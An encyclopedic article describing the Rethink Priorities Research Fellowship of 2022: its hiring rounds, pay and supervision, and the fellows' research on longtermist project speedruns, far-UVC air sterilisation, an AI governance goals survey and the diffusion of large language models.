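# The Rethink Priorities Research Fellowship of 2022

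## How the fellowship was set up and how fellows were chosen

The Rethink Priorities Research Fellowship was a paid, temporary research post for people early in their research careers or moving into a new field. Rethink Priorities (RP), a nonprofit research organisation that began work in 2018, took on 13 fellows in 2022. It advertised places in teams studying artificial intelligence (AI), the long-term future and animal welfare.

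RP advises foundations and charities on where their money and effort would do the most good. Its staff work remotely. In 2022 its two chief executives were Marcus Davis, who focused on animal welfare and operations, and Peter Wildeford, whose responsibilities included work on the long-term future. In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2022) reported that it had spent about $7.5 million and produced about 60 pieces of research. Roughly a third of these were commissioned, and the main client was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

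Rethink Priorities (RP) is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare causes as different as malaria and factory farming, then try to direct donations and careers accordingly. Some are longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. They usually argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so anything that lastingly changes their prospects matters a great deal. Longtermists therefore pay special attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many consider advanced AI a main source of this risk. That concern led RP to work on AI governance, which involves studying and making the rules, institutions and policies that shape how AI is developed and used.

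### The programme of 2021

Rethink Priorities (RP) had run a temporary scheme once before, in 2021. It received nearly 665 applications early that year and offered 11 places. Nine people came as visiting fellows and two as interns. They worked between June and September, spread across farmed and wild animal welfare, longtermism, operations research and RP's surveys of the EA movement.

Abraham Rowe, the chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities (RP), said in RP's public question-and-answer session in November 2021 that the intake had doubled the small organisation's size for three months. He thought the strain had been useful because it tested procedures that RP would need as it grew. Exit surveys of the fellows, interns and managers were mostly positive, and RP announced that it would host a second round in 2022.

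By the November session, RP had not decided what form that second round would take. Its staff could not yet promise fellowships for the northern summer of 2022, and they were considering permanent assistant posts alongside or instead of temporary places. RP eventually advertised both.

### Two hiring rounds

Rethink Priorities (2021) advertised the first of the new fellowships, in AI governance and strategy, in October 2021, alongside three other jobs in longtermist research and management. The deadline was 24 October. Linch Zhang, then one of RP's two longtermist researchers, wrote the invitation on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and named Michael Aird and Wildeford as future colleagues. RP planned this fellowship for January to March 2022 to suit people in the southern hemisphere, where those months are the summer break.

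Zhang listed both attractions and drawbacks for applicants. The attractions included good mentorship and research that bears on real decisions. The drawbacks included less freedom to choose one's subject than in academia and the absence of any senior longtermist researcher. Zhang later withdrew part of the complaint about freedom after finding that RP allowed more than the list implied. The lack of senior people was a real limitation for a scheme meant to train newcomers, and Zhang and Aird had each been at RP for only about a year.

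The second round was much bigger. In March 2022 Rethink Priorities (2022) invited applications by 17 April for fellowships in three teams: AI Governance and Strategy, General Longtermism, and Animal Welfare. The global health team was also hiring in that round, but for a permanent research assistant rather than a fellow. RP said it had opened this many junior positions because the movement had too few trained researchers, and it hoped to ease the shortage by bringing on people early in their careers.

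Fellowships lasted three to five months. Fellows in the two longtermist teams were to lead or share in research projects "just as our Researchers do", while finding out whether the work suited them. RP described the animal welfare fellowship as a chance to build research skills beside experienced colleagues, which sounds more like an apprenticeship. Research assistants earned the same salary as fellows but held permanent jobs and mainly supported other people's projects, so a fellow could have the more independent role despite being temporary.

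RP could hire in most countries. Staff explained in the November session that an international employment company acted as the formal employer of staff and fellows wherever they lived. Most posts were open to anyone who could work at least 20 hours a week, on a schedule they chose. RP also let its staff spend up to a tenth of their hours on professional development or their own projects.

### Pay

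RP advertised the fellows' salary as $63,000 to $67,000 without saying "per year", but it was almost certainly a yearly rate. The same advertisement gave the same range for permanent research assistants, whose pay would hardly be quoted any other way. As a lump sum for three months, $63,000 would amount to $252,000 a year, when RP's chief executives had been earning $103,959 only a few months earlier. RP's later advertisements also suggest a yearly rate. One, for a researcher on compute governance (the control of the computing power that AI needs), stated full-time pay by the year. Another based the salary on a 40-hour week and reduced it in proportion for anyone working less.

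On that reading, a full-time fellow earned between $15,750 and $16,750 for three months, and between $26,250 and about $27,900 for five. A fellow working the usual minimum of 20 hours would have received half.

The pay was generous compared with that of the Happier Lives Institute's *2022 Summer Research Fellowship*, which offered $500 a week for seven weeks. The institute studies how to improve people's wellbeing, and its fellowship was also remote and open to people testing their fit for research.

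| Fellowship in 2022 | Length | Pay per week | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP, 40 hours a week | 3 months | about $1,210 to $1,290 | $15,750 to $16,750 |
| RP, 40 hours a week | 5 months | about $1,210 to $1,290 | $26,250 to $27,900 |
| RP, 20 hours a week | 3 months | about $605 to $645 | $7,875 to $8,375 |
| RP, 20 hours a week | 5 months | about $605 to $645 | $13,125 to $13,960 |
| Happier Lives Institute | 7 weeks | $500 | $3,500 |

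Full-time fellows at RP earned about two and a half times as much per week as the institute's fellows. The hourly gap was narrower. The institute asked for at least 200 hours in all, so it paid at most $17.50 an hour, compared with $30 to $32 at RP. It was also recruiting largely among students and recent graduates for a summer project, whereas RP also hoped to attract working researchers who were thinking of changing field. RP's fellows had access to its staff benefits, including unlimited time off and various stipends. For someone with rent to pay, the length of the contract probably mattered as much as the rate, since RP offered five months of salaried work and the institute's $500 a week for seven weeks was closer to a bursary.

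### From application to offer

No public account describes the full selection process for the 2022 fellows. The outline below is based on what RP's staff wrote about hiring in late 2021 and on a general description from a later careers page, so some details may have differed for the fellowships.

Candidates first completed an application that took two hours or less, then took skills tests, which RP marked without knowing whose they were. RP turned away a substantial share of the remaining candidates after every stage, so only the strongest spent much time on the process. Staff said in the November session that they cared little about formal degrees if a person could do the work. They had also been moving paid work trials earlier in the process so that applying would not be a financial hardship.

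The selection process also included interviews, at least later on. On its careers page, Rethink Priorities lists an application form, interviews and paid assessment tasks as the typical steps, and says the process takes about six weeks from the closing date. On that timetable, offers would have gone out around the end of May, given the deadline of 17 April 2022.

In the 2021 round, Zhang wanted an intern with a background in biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks, because RP had nobody in the field. Zhang encouraged promising people to apply, lined up outside specialists as possible co-advisers, and expected anyone trained in biology to find some of the test questions easier. But the strongest candidates had neither the background nor much interest in the subject. RP took no biosecurity intern, which suggests that good test scores counted for more than the needs of a particular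 project.

Blind marking had its limits. One of RP's staff warned in the same session that the process was "far from perfect" and could easily miss very good researchers. People already in the effective altruism (EA) movement may also have had an advantage. RP guessed that about a third of the applicants in its big 2022 round were committed effective altruists, yet a staff member had said in November 2021 that almost all of RP's hires came from EA. That remark predates the round and covers every kind of job, so it doesn't show who got the fellowships. But it would be consistent with a test that favours habits of reasoning taught in EA groups, such as putting numbers on one's uncertainty.

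RP took more care over another advantage, knowing the right person. Zhang, who was partly responsible for hiring in the October 2021 round, declined private calls with potential applicants because Zhang might accidentally reveal what RP was looking for, which would be unfair to candidates outside Zhang's network. Questions went on the public forum instead, where everyone could read the answers, and Zhang invited readers to object if they thought the policy was bad. A colleague added that if a half-hour conversation about a job seemed worth the time, a two-hour first stage probably was too, and the candidate would learn more from it.

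For the March 2022 round, RP held two webinars on 5 April, one on the longtermist and AI positions and the other on animal welfare and global health. These gave all candidates the same chance to hear from the organisation. RP kept its rule against private meetings after both rounds, telling applicants on its later careers page that hiring staff will refuse them.

### Why there is no acceptance rate

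In its last hiring round before the summer of 2022, which must have been the spring round, RP received 2,172 applications from 1,636 people for 17 roles. The fellowship's acceptance rate can't be calculated by dividing the 13 fellows by the 1,636 applicants, because neither number is the right one for that calculation.

The 1,636 people include applicants for all 17 roles, not just the fellowships. Three of the 11 research openings in the March advertisement were fellowships, and the other six roles were presumably the operations jobs that RP was filling at the same time. RP encouraged candidates to apply for as many jobs as they liked, and they made an average of 1.3 applications each. RP gave no breakdown by role, so the number of people who applied for a fellowship is unknown.

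Not all 13 fellows were hired in this round. At least one had started work in February, before the advertisement appeared. RP did not publish how many fellowships were available in the spring or how many it awarded. The 2021 figures give a rough acceptance rate because they cover a single programme with a single intake. No such rate can be calculated for the 2022 fellowship, although RP's jobs in general were hard to get that year.

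### What RP wanted from the programme, and who supervised

In an end-of-year article on its new staff, Rethink Priorities (2022) gave the fellowship two goals. The first was to help fellows "test, build, and demonstrate their fit for further work", at RP or elsewhere in the movement. The second was to help RP's permanent staff become better managers by having them manage fellows.

Both goals go back to 2021, and the second was important in its own right. In the November session, staff said that a shortage of people able to manage others was limiting RP's growth more than any shortage of talented candidates. One of them vaguely recalled this as a main reason RP had given each intern an individual manager the summer before. A year later the problem had eased but remained. In its review of 2022, RP estimated the chance that each of eight obstacles would interrupt its growth. Under its fastest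 growth plan, limited management capacity was the most likely to do so, at 35 percent. RP considered having researchers supervise fellows first, as one way to find future managers among them.

The two goals can conflict. A fellow who has only a few months gains most from an experienced supervisor, but the programme was partly meant to give supervisors experience. RP knew how much work supervising involved. Drawing on the 2021 programme, its staff advised other organisations that a manager should draft a work plan before the newcomer arrives, have a backup project ready, and then meet the person regularly to set goals and give feedback. After the 2021 programme, RP's managers had asked for better training and for clearer priorities among the programme's aims.

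Public records mostly don't show who managed each fellow in 2022, though the leaders of the longtermist teams are known. Zhang became a research manager and led the General Longtermism team from January 2022. In a report on that team for Rethink Priorities, Zhang offered to add a chart of who reported to whom if readers wanted one. Some fellows may have reported directly to Zhang and others to one of the team's permanent researchers.

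Aird, by then a senior research manager, co-led the AI Governance and Strategy team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni and also advised on the General Longtermism team's work. El-Dakhakhni joined RP during 2022 after a career in technology policy, including at Uber and the Obama White House. Wildeford oversaw longtermist research as a whole, and there is no evidence that he supervised fellows himself. RP had several senior research managers in animal welfare who could have supervised fellows, but no published source connects any of them with a particular fellow.

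These leaders were learning to run teams while the department grew quickly. The longtermism department had three people at the start of 2022 and 19 by the time of RP's review in the autumn, including fellows, research assistants and temporary contractors. A fellow who arrived in September joined a department several times larger than it had been in February, with managers who had had most of a year to practise.

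### Seven fellows in summer, 13 by the end of the year

RP published two counts of its fellows in 2022. In the summer, it expected to have worked with seven between late 2021 and the end of August. In its article at the end of the year, it said it had welcomed 13 in 2022. The counts differ largely because they cover different periods. At least six of the 13 must have started after August, and more than six if any of the seven started before 2022.

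Zhang's report on the General Longtermism team lists some of the fellows. Max Räuker joined as a fellow in February 2022 and left in May to work on AI governance. Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien, three of the later arrivals, became fellows in September. The others' names and starting months are not public.

The team therefore never had all its fellows at once, unlike the 2021 programme, when everyone came for the same summer. Räuker had left almost four months before the next three arrived. At the end of November, those three worked alongside four permanent members. For 2023, RP planned to keep this pattern at least in AI governance, with a core of permanent researchers and "rotating fellows".

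## What fellows on the General Longtermism team worked on

In 2022 the General Longtermism team looked for large new projects that might reduce existential risk, and four fellows helped. Max Räuker took part from February to May. Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien started in September and were still fellows in November, when much of the money that might have funded such projects disappeared.

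The fullest account of the fellows' work is Linch Zhang's report on the team for Rethink Priorities, which covers January to November 2022. Zhang described the team's work but did not evaluate it. Zhang also led the team and was writing partly for possible funders and recruits, so the report is more useful for learning how the fellows spent their time than for judging the quality of their results.

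### From a few hundred ideas to a shortlist

The team's main aim was to bring about megaprojects, meaning projects that could usefully spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing existential risk. Zhang planned to narrow a long list of ideas to between five and ten, then recruit a founder for the best of them. In a smaller effort alongside this, the team started with capable founders and looked for projects to suit them. In another, RP gave administrative support to organisations that others had already set up.

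The team first gathered a few hundred ideas, some its own and the rest from existing lists and conversations with experts. It then removed duplicates and anything too vague, too weak or too hard to expand, which left slightly more than 100. Staff scored each idea on five weighted factors: impact at scale, feasibility, potential harm, cost, and whether the team was well placed to work on it. They chose an idea for closer study if it scored high, if the scorers disagreed widely about it, or if something else about it interested them.

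Zhang admitted that this was a "clean retelling" of a messier process. Zhang first attempted the scoring model, then Räuker and Renan Araujo, a permanent researcher, took it over. Araujo finished it with Marie Buhl, a research assistant who joined in August. The model took account of the team's strengths, so a low score did not necessarily mean an idea was bad for everyone.

### The speedruns

The next step was a research speedrun, a shallow investigation of one idea that took about ten hours. The researcher defined the project, roughly estimated its cost-effectiveness, and looked for risks and for people already doing the work. Fellows and research assistants did the speedruns in their first months on the team, usually with no background in the subject. RP thought the practice would be good for them.

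The team planned to complete 20 speedruns before reviewing its progress, and had finished 13 when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Zhang credited the 13 to all four fellows and Buhl. But Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, the introduction to the published series, dates all 13 to the autumn, months after Räuker had left the team. Either Räuker contributed after leaving or the date is approximate.

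RP decided to publish only three. The table gives the fate of 12 of the 13.

| Idea | What happened to the speedrun |
|---|---|
| Prizes for AI alignment research | Published |
| Rapid growth of food production in a nuclear winter | Published |
| Affordable, high-quality protective equipment | Published |
| Support for independent researchers | Grew into a larger study |
| An AI auditing organisation | Confidential |
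| An AI whistleblowing organisation | Confidential |
| An AI ethics organisation | Too much work to publish |
| A hub for AI safety or AI governance | Too much work to publish |
| Manuals for restarting civilisation | Too much work to publish |
| A ranking of the team's AI ideas | Too much work to publish |
| Training programmes for new researchers | Mainly of internal use, and too much work to publish |
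| Coordination of the biosecurity community by RP | Mainly of internal use |

RP published three speedruns that were nearly readable already and had not led to a longer project, rather than the team's favourites, so the selection probably leaves out some of the more promising ideas.

Of the three, only O'Brien's is clearly a fellow's work. O'Brien spent about 16 hours on the speedrun, which Rethink Priorities published in its series. It proposes a heavily advertised contest with prizes of tens of millions of dollars or more. Entrants would have to solve hard problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. O'Brien judged the contest by the hours of research it might attract, using the Millennium Prizes as a model. Since 2000, these have offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. O'Brien took an outside estimate that people had spent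 a million hours on one of the problems and multiplied it by seven.

O'Brien guessed that a reasonably successful alignment contest might attract a fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours. That would add about 5 percent to the 3.1 million hours that O'Brien thought people had already spent on AI safety. Each hour would cost about $5,700 with a $1 billion prize, or about $570 if a $100 million prize drew the same entries.

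O'Brien recognised that the comparison with mathematics was weak. Mathematicians attach great prestige to the Millennium problems, and a new contest would have to build its prestige from nothing. Alignment researchers also had not agreed on a question worth such a sum. O'Brien was "mildly excited" in the end, but only about a very well-run contest.

Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on food considered pilot schemes for foods such as seaweed and leaf protein, which might keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked out the sun. It put the cost at about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, with a 70 percent confidence interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The model gave a new answer every time the author refreshed it, sometimes negative, so the author took the median of 11 positive results. The estimate met the team's looser standard of $500 million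 but not its stricter one of $100 million. The author advised Rethink Priorities against starting such a project, partly because better-qualified organisations were already working on it.

*Speedrun* (Buhl, 2023) covered protective equipment. The food study refers to that investigation as its author's own earlier work, so Buhl probably wrote both. Buhl's 15 hours on protective equipment led to a more favourable view. Rethink Priorities gave the idea a 60 percent chance of belonging in the team's top 20, leaving aside whether RP was the right organisation to pursue it.

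Speedruns seem to have changed the team's mind fairly often. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 list *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, the team expected to drop about 40 percent of its new ideas after five to ten hours of further study, which it said was roughly the rate in late 2022.

### Kraprayoon's work on ultraviolet light

Of the four, Kraprayoon left the most detailed public record. He studied whether mass installation of ultraviolet-C (UVC) lamps, which disable viruses and bacteria in the air, could help prevent catastrophic pandemics. Most lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can damage skin and eyes, so installers put them inside air ducts or high in a room, where they clean the air as it circulates. Far-UVC lamps, which emit light at 222 nanometres, are probably safe to shine directly on people. They could disinfect surfaces and the air between people standing close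 together, but they were too expensive for widespread use.

Kraprayoon found the case reasonably convincing. He and researchers from 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that represents medical trial volunteers, published *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* in 2022. They argued that indoor air standards covered chemicals and dust but not infection. They estimated that widespread ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light would cut the transmission of a measles-like disease by 68 percent, and that upgrading every commercial building in the United States would cost about $214 billion.

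The authors then sent the report to five outside experts and rewrote it. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks [revised]* calls the earlier version "misphrased, misleading, or mathematically underspecified in several places", but stands by its overall conclusion. It estimates that ideal use of these measures in all American public buildings would reduce the spread of respiratory illness by 30 to 75 percent, with a median of 52.5 percent, and would cost $120 billion to $420 billion. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the first version, which covered different diseases and buildings, but the first version's single numbers suggested far more precision than the evidence allowed.

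The economic case remained fairly thin. The authors valued a 1 percent cut in the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at $100 billion, and thought the upgrade would very likely cut the risk by more than that. Given their cost estimates, it would need to cut the risk by 1.2 to 4.2 percent to pay for itself through pandemic prevention alone. Fewer ordinary colds and cases of flu would also help offset the cost.

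One reader of the revised version also questioned how quickly the lamps could clean a room. Coronaviruses are unusually easy to disable with ultraviolet light, the reader wrote, so estimates from tests on them might be too optimistic for other germs. The authors accepted the point in a reply, which said that all the estimates they had seen came from the virus that causes COVID-19 or from tuberculosis, which is also susceptible.

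The paper suggested grants to speed up the upgrade rather than pay for all of it. They ranged from $25,000 for a model of how disease spreads through a population to $200 million for a programme of safety studies, field trials and advocacy. Kraprayoon and 1Day Sooner also submitted a comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had asked the public for information on indoor air quality. Zhang mentioned the comment in the report on the team but did not say whether it had any effect.

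Public attitudes were another possible obstacle. In November and December 2022, Kraprayoon worked with RP's survey team on four online surveys of American adults. Rethink Priorities describes the resulting report as the culmination of his fellowship. In the first survey, 1,289 people said whether they had heard of the technology. In the second, 1,941 people answered questions about their support and their worries. In the third, 2,490 people compared types of lamp, with or without diagrams. The last survey tested different messages and names on 3,508 people.

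Few respondents knew about far-UVC, but after reading a description, about 81 percent supported using germicidal ultraviolet light. Support rose to about 87 percent if more research showed that it was safe and effective, but regulatory approval made little difference. The most common concern was that the lamps needed more testing. These figures probably overstate support, since the description explained how the lamps could prevent illness and most respondents knew little else about them.

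Two results went against what people in the field expected. Respondents slightly preferred far-UVC to lamps placed high in a room, even though far-UVC shines directly on people, possibly because the survey warned that the other lamps could damage skin and eyes. Kraprayoon also concluded that leaving "UV" out of the name made no significant difference. The detailed results do show a barely significant effect for far-UVC, but average support was 5.27 without "UV" in the name and 5.16 with it, a gap that would hardly justify renaming the technology.

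### Recruitment into AI safety, and whistleblowing

Räuker's main study is much harder to assess. In April 2022 Räuker examined how people enter AI safety research and asked several researchers and community organisers about projects that might bring more people into the field. According to Rethink Priorities, this produced two ideas that looked practical enough to pilot and could be expanded if they worked. Zhang did not say what they were. Räuker then moved to AI governance, and nobody else pursued the ideas. Zhang still liked them and offered to share the unpublished drafts.

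It is not publicly known who did the whistleblowing study. Zhang listed whistleblowing among the topics that the fellows and Buhl had researched beyond the speedrun stage, but did not give it its own section. The speedrun on setting up an AI whistleblowing organisation was confidential, and no later publication from the study is known.

In a report, Zhang linked Kraprayoon to research on air sterilisation, Räuker to recruitment and Buhl to support for independent researchers, and said that two more studies were not ready to summarise. Williamson or O'Brien, the two fellows without a named study, may have worked on these, but they could also have shared the work or passed it to someone else. Williamson's contribution is the least clear, since Zhang credited Williamson only as part of the group.

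### What the work cost

From January through November 2022, the team did about 54.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) months of research and spent about $721,000, or roughly $13,200 per FTE month. Of that monthly figure, about $9,900 was direct cost, mostly pay, and $3,300 was the team's share of RP's operations costs.

The total includes the cost of the permanent staff and part of the executives' time, so it does not show what a fellow cost. Much of the permanent staff's work had little to do with the fellows. For example, Araujo ran a camp in Peru for Brazilian university students, and Ben Snodin, a senior researcher, spent most of April to September on a careers service for professionals.

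The four fellows supplied at most about 13 of the 54.5 months, assuming they all worked full time for every month they were listed. At the salary RP advertised in March, their pay would have been at most about $73,000, or a tenth of the team's spending.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022, about two months after Williamson, Kraprayoon and O'Brien had started. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had been a major source of longtermist money. Zhang had recommended 16 grants for the fund in a separate role and now considered their moral and legal status very uncertain. Technology shares had also fallen heavily during the year. Zhang guessed, without calculating carefully, that the two losses together had left effective altruism with about a quarter of the money it had in January.

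Megaprojects made much less sense in those conditions. The team stopped its speedruns to reconsider, and the cost-effectiveness standards in the finished speedruns were probably out of date before RP published them. The scoring model also became less useful when it was nearly ready to share.

FTX was only one reason the team changed course. The team had already drifted towards smaller projects because good ones were easier to find, and people outside it had criticised the idea of megaprojects. Its finances were less at risk than its strategy, because it had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023.

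Zhang saw two leading options for 2023, which were to keep looking for new projects or to join RP's AI Governance and Strategy team. The team kept looking but with smaller ambitions, and by March it hoped to launch two or three projects that year, as Buhl wrote in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* (2023). It later renamed itself the Existential Security Team and cut about 300 ideas to 20, spending no more than about an hour on each.

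Some of the fellows' subjects were still on that list, which Rethink Priorities published so that others could use it too. It still included alignment prizes, but with awards of hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of dollars. The team also suggested looking for buyers for far-UVC lamps, possibly on factory farms. It left the lamps to others because it had decided to spend 2023 only on projects that might reduce the risk from AI.

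## What fellows on the AI governance and animal welfare teams worked on

The AI Governance and Strategy team studied which policies, agreements and company practices might reduce extreme risks from AI. RP set up the team in late 2021, and a year later it had 12 people, including fellows, contractors and a research assistant.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. In 2021 it recommended a contract of $612,185 for research on AI governance, which it thought might inform its own grants in AI policy. It later recommended another $2,728,319 over two years to expand the work. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay on the funder's approach, explains that it was hard to tell which goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the outcome of advanced AI. As a result, much of the money went to research on that question.

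Much of what the team wrote never became public. Rethink Priorities said this was because some reports were commissioned by a client and others contained information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. It also said the team had done some projects quickly for one purpose and didn't think them worth rewriting for other readers. A fellow could therefore have spent months on useful work without any of it being published.

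### Who the fellows were

In a mid-2022 update, Rethink Priorities named six people on the team and their projects but did not say what positions they held. Other sources give the positions of three of them.

| Person | Project in mid-2022 | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Cottier | How AI technology spreads | Fellow |
| Max Räuker | Survey on goals for AI governance | Fellow on the General Longtermism team until May, then unconfirmed |
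| Abi Olvera | Database of AI policy ideas | Unconfirmed |
| Alex Lintz | Retreat for AI strategists | Unconfirmed |
| Ashwin Acharya | Retreat for AI strategists | Permanent researcher |
| Shaun Ee | Layered defences against AI accidents | Permanent associate researcher |

Cottier wrote in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that he did the project "mostly during a Fellowship" with the team. Räuker changed teams after the earlier study of recruitment into AI safety, and may well have remained a fellow. Neither Olvera nor Lintz appears on RP's list of permanent staff hired in 2022, so they may have been fellows, but they could also have been contractors or have started permanent jobs in late 2021.

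ERA Fellowship's *2023 Mentors* lists Onni Aarne as an associate researcher on the team, studying technical ways to govern computing power. Aarne is also not on the list of 2022 hires, and could have been a fellow first or joined directly in 2023.

### The survey on intermediate goals

People working on AI governance broadly agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but agreed much less about what to do. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was meant to find out what they thought and how much they disagreed. Räuker worked on it, Michael Aird helped run it, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the project, helped develop it. In October and November 2022, the team sent it to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable, and 107 (47 percent) replied.

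The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular intervention. An example from global health is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. Respondents rated 53 such goals for AI and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan by which humanity might get through the development of very powerful AI safely. Two further questions were about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when respondents expected transformative AI, usually understood as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

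RP at first shared the results only with people who asked for access. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, which it said was partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. Aird discussed the findings at length in a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*.

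Several of the most popular goals concerned computing hardware. Respondents favoured securing and monitoring very large clusters of AI chips around the world, and more American or British government spending on security features in the chips. These features might let an inspector check where chips are and how they are used without entering the building. A treaty would probably require such checks. Respondents also favoured better coordination among the leading AI companies, more awareness of the dangers among those companies' staff, and a lower chance of war between great powers. They disliked more government spending on general AI research, which could speed up progress without making it safer.

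Respondents who proposed their own goals suggested outside auditors for AI companies, slower progress in AI capabilities, better decisions by policymakers, and exercises to anticipate how AI might develop.

The main question asked how excited or worried respondents would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. Aird thought respondents would assume a careful funder, so a high rating does not mean they would welcome just anyone pursuing the goal. The list of goals left out most field-building work because the team thought its value was too obvious to ask about.

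Aird reported a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the ratings, which were on a scale from -3 to 3. It would have been 2 if the answers had been spread evenly over the seven points, so there was some agreement, but people still differed a good deal. They were also only moderately sure of their answers, on average choosing a point near the middle of a scale for how likely more research or debate was to change them.

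On plans, Aird described five main candidates to Hear This Idea:

- an international system to monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, perhaps with institutions like those that oversee nuclear technology
- similar restrictions led by the United States and its allies
- voluntary coordination among leading companies, which might later become regulation
- a single company that builds a safe AI just powerful enough to help end the period of greatest danger
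- many partial safeguards, with institutions that adapt as they go

Aird drew these partly from the survey and partly from other discussions, and did not say how many respondents backed each. Some conflict with each other. For example, the controls the United States imposed on chip exports to China in October 2022 may help an American-led system but make an international one harder to negotiate. Better ways to track chips would help both, which may be one reason hardware got such high ratings.

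Aird also said that a survey of people working on AI risk, apparently this one, put a 50% chance of transformative AI at roughly 2042. A larger survey of machine learning researchers put it at about 2060. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on AI risk, so the earlier date partly reflects who answered. Aird estimated that the team, then about eight people, made up roughly a tenth of the field, which implies a field of about 80, so the 229 people were not all specialists.

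The survey's respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT, and the team conceded in a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement that later readers might notice "odd omissions". Two training programmes had nonetheless put the survey on their reading lists. The team thought it might repeat the survey in a year or two, but no repeat is known.

Other papers addressed parts of the question. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 responded to its 50 statements. Its question was narrower because it covered only the companies' own conduct. *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 literature review, found that the field still lacked clarity about its own lines of research. RP later commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, which set out how each proposed project might work, who was already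 doing it, and its advantages and drawbacks. Such analysis is still needed after a poll, because ratings show which goals people like but not whether achieving them would help.

### How language models spread

Cottier's fellowship project was about diffusion, the spread of AI models, data, algorithms and code from one developer to others. This can happen through open publication, reproduction by a rival, leaks or theft.

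Diffusion matters for safety because it can both increase and reduce the risks from AI. In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (2022), Cottier argued that it can speed up AI progress and increase the number of groups able to misuse a powerful system or release one too early. But it can also let outsiders scrutinise the leading companies, help researchers study how to make AI safe, and improve defences against misuse.

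In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) identified nine models similar to GPT-3 that had been developed since OpenAI announced it in May 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Cottier compiled a database of case studies to trace how each developer had built its model and what had helped or hindered the work.

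According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), models like GPT-3 at first spread mainly through what Cottier called incremental research. Developers made small changes to known methods and produced a comparable model, but did not release it. So for about two years, a group that wanted a model like GPT-3 generally had to build its own. Cottier explained that this changed in May 2022, when Meta openly published OPT-175B and made a GPT-3-like model much more accessible. Open publication then became the main way such models spread.

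The main obstacle was access to enough computing power. Open-source software made the work easier, and the publicity around GPT-3 encouraged others to attempt it. The effect of publicity complicates efforts to slow diffusion by keeping a model's details secret, since showing what the model can do may be enough to attract competitors.

In *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance* (2022), Cottier compared computing power, data and algorithmic insights, all of which a developer needs, by how hard each is to create independently and how easily others can share it. He concluded that limiting access matters for all three, but most for computing power, and recommended a mix of policies. He also expected rising costs to make later models harder to replicate.

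Nine cases from about two years are a small base for predictions about much more powerful AI. But the finding about openness has held up well. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have since published models far more capable than GPT-3. This partly weakens the argument from rising costs, because once one rich developer releases a model, nobody else has to pay to reproduce it. Computing power also remained a priority at RP. In mid-2023, RP was recruiting a researcher on the subject, and Aird's team was studying the effects of US chip controls.

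### The policy database and other projects

Olvera's database has the same practical purpose as the survey, which was one of its two largest sources. Aird thought it odd that nobody had yet listed all the AI policies the US government might adopt in the next five to ten years, and attributed this to how few people worked in the field. Olvera gathered ideas from public reports, conversations and private documents, and RP announced the database in June 2023. Most entries had rough scores for impact, feasibility, specificity and confidence.

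RP warned that these scores were not rigorous. Olvera made most of the choices alone, and the database had little information on the harm a policy might do. People had to request access, because many of the ideas came from drafts that their authors would not have shared publicly.

Much larger collections now exist. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, launched a public tool for searching proposals sent to the Trump administration (IFP, 2025). According to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025), the tool holds more than 4,700 recommendations, which AI extracted from 10,068 submissions. It covers everything from infrastructure to government purchasing, whereas Olvera gave priority to ideas that might prevent a catastrophe. Policymakers can't judge which proposals are good from a collection's size or search function.

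Acharya and Lintz's retreat took place in September 2022, with around 35 researchers and practitioners. Rethink Priorities reported that attendees in an exit survey rated it many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Other members of the team researched agreements between the United States and China, ways to restrict the use of AI chips, and rewards for people who find safety problems in AI systems. Fellows may have done some of this work, but RP's list of projects does not credit individuals.

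### Animal welfare

RP's reviews of 2022 do not name any animal welfare fellows. The department's best-documented fellow, Hannah McKay, almost certainly belonged to the previous year's programme. RP hired her as a permanent research assistant in 2022 and mentioned her earlier fellowship, during which she had studied how AI could monitor wild animals' welfare through their calls. A repost, LaptrinhX's *Monitoring Wild Animal Welfare via Vocalizations* (2021), dates the study to 10 December 2021. McKay signed it as a "visiting fellow", the title RP used in 2021.

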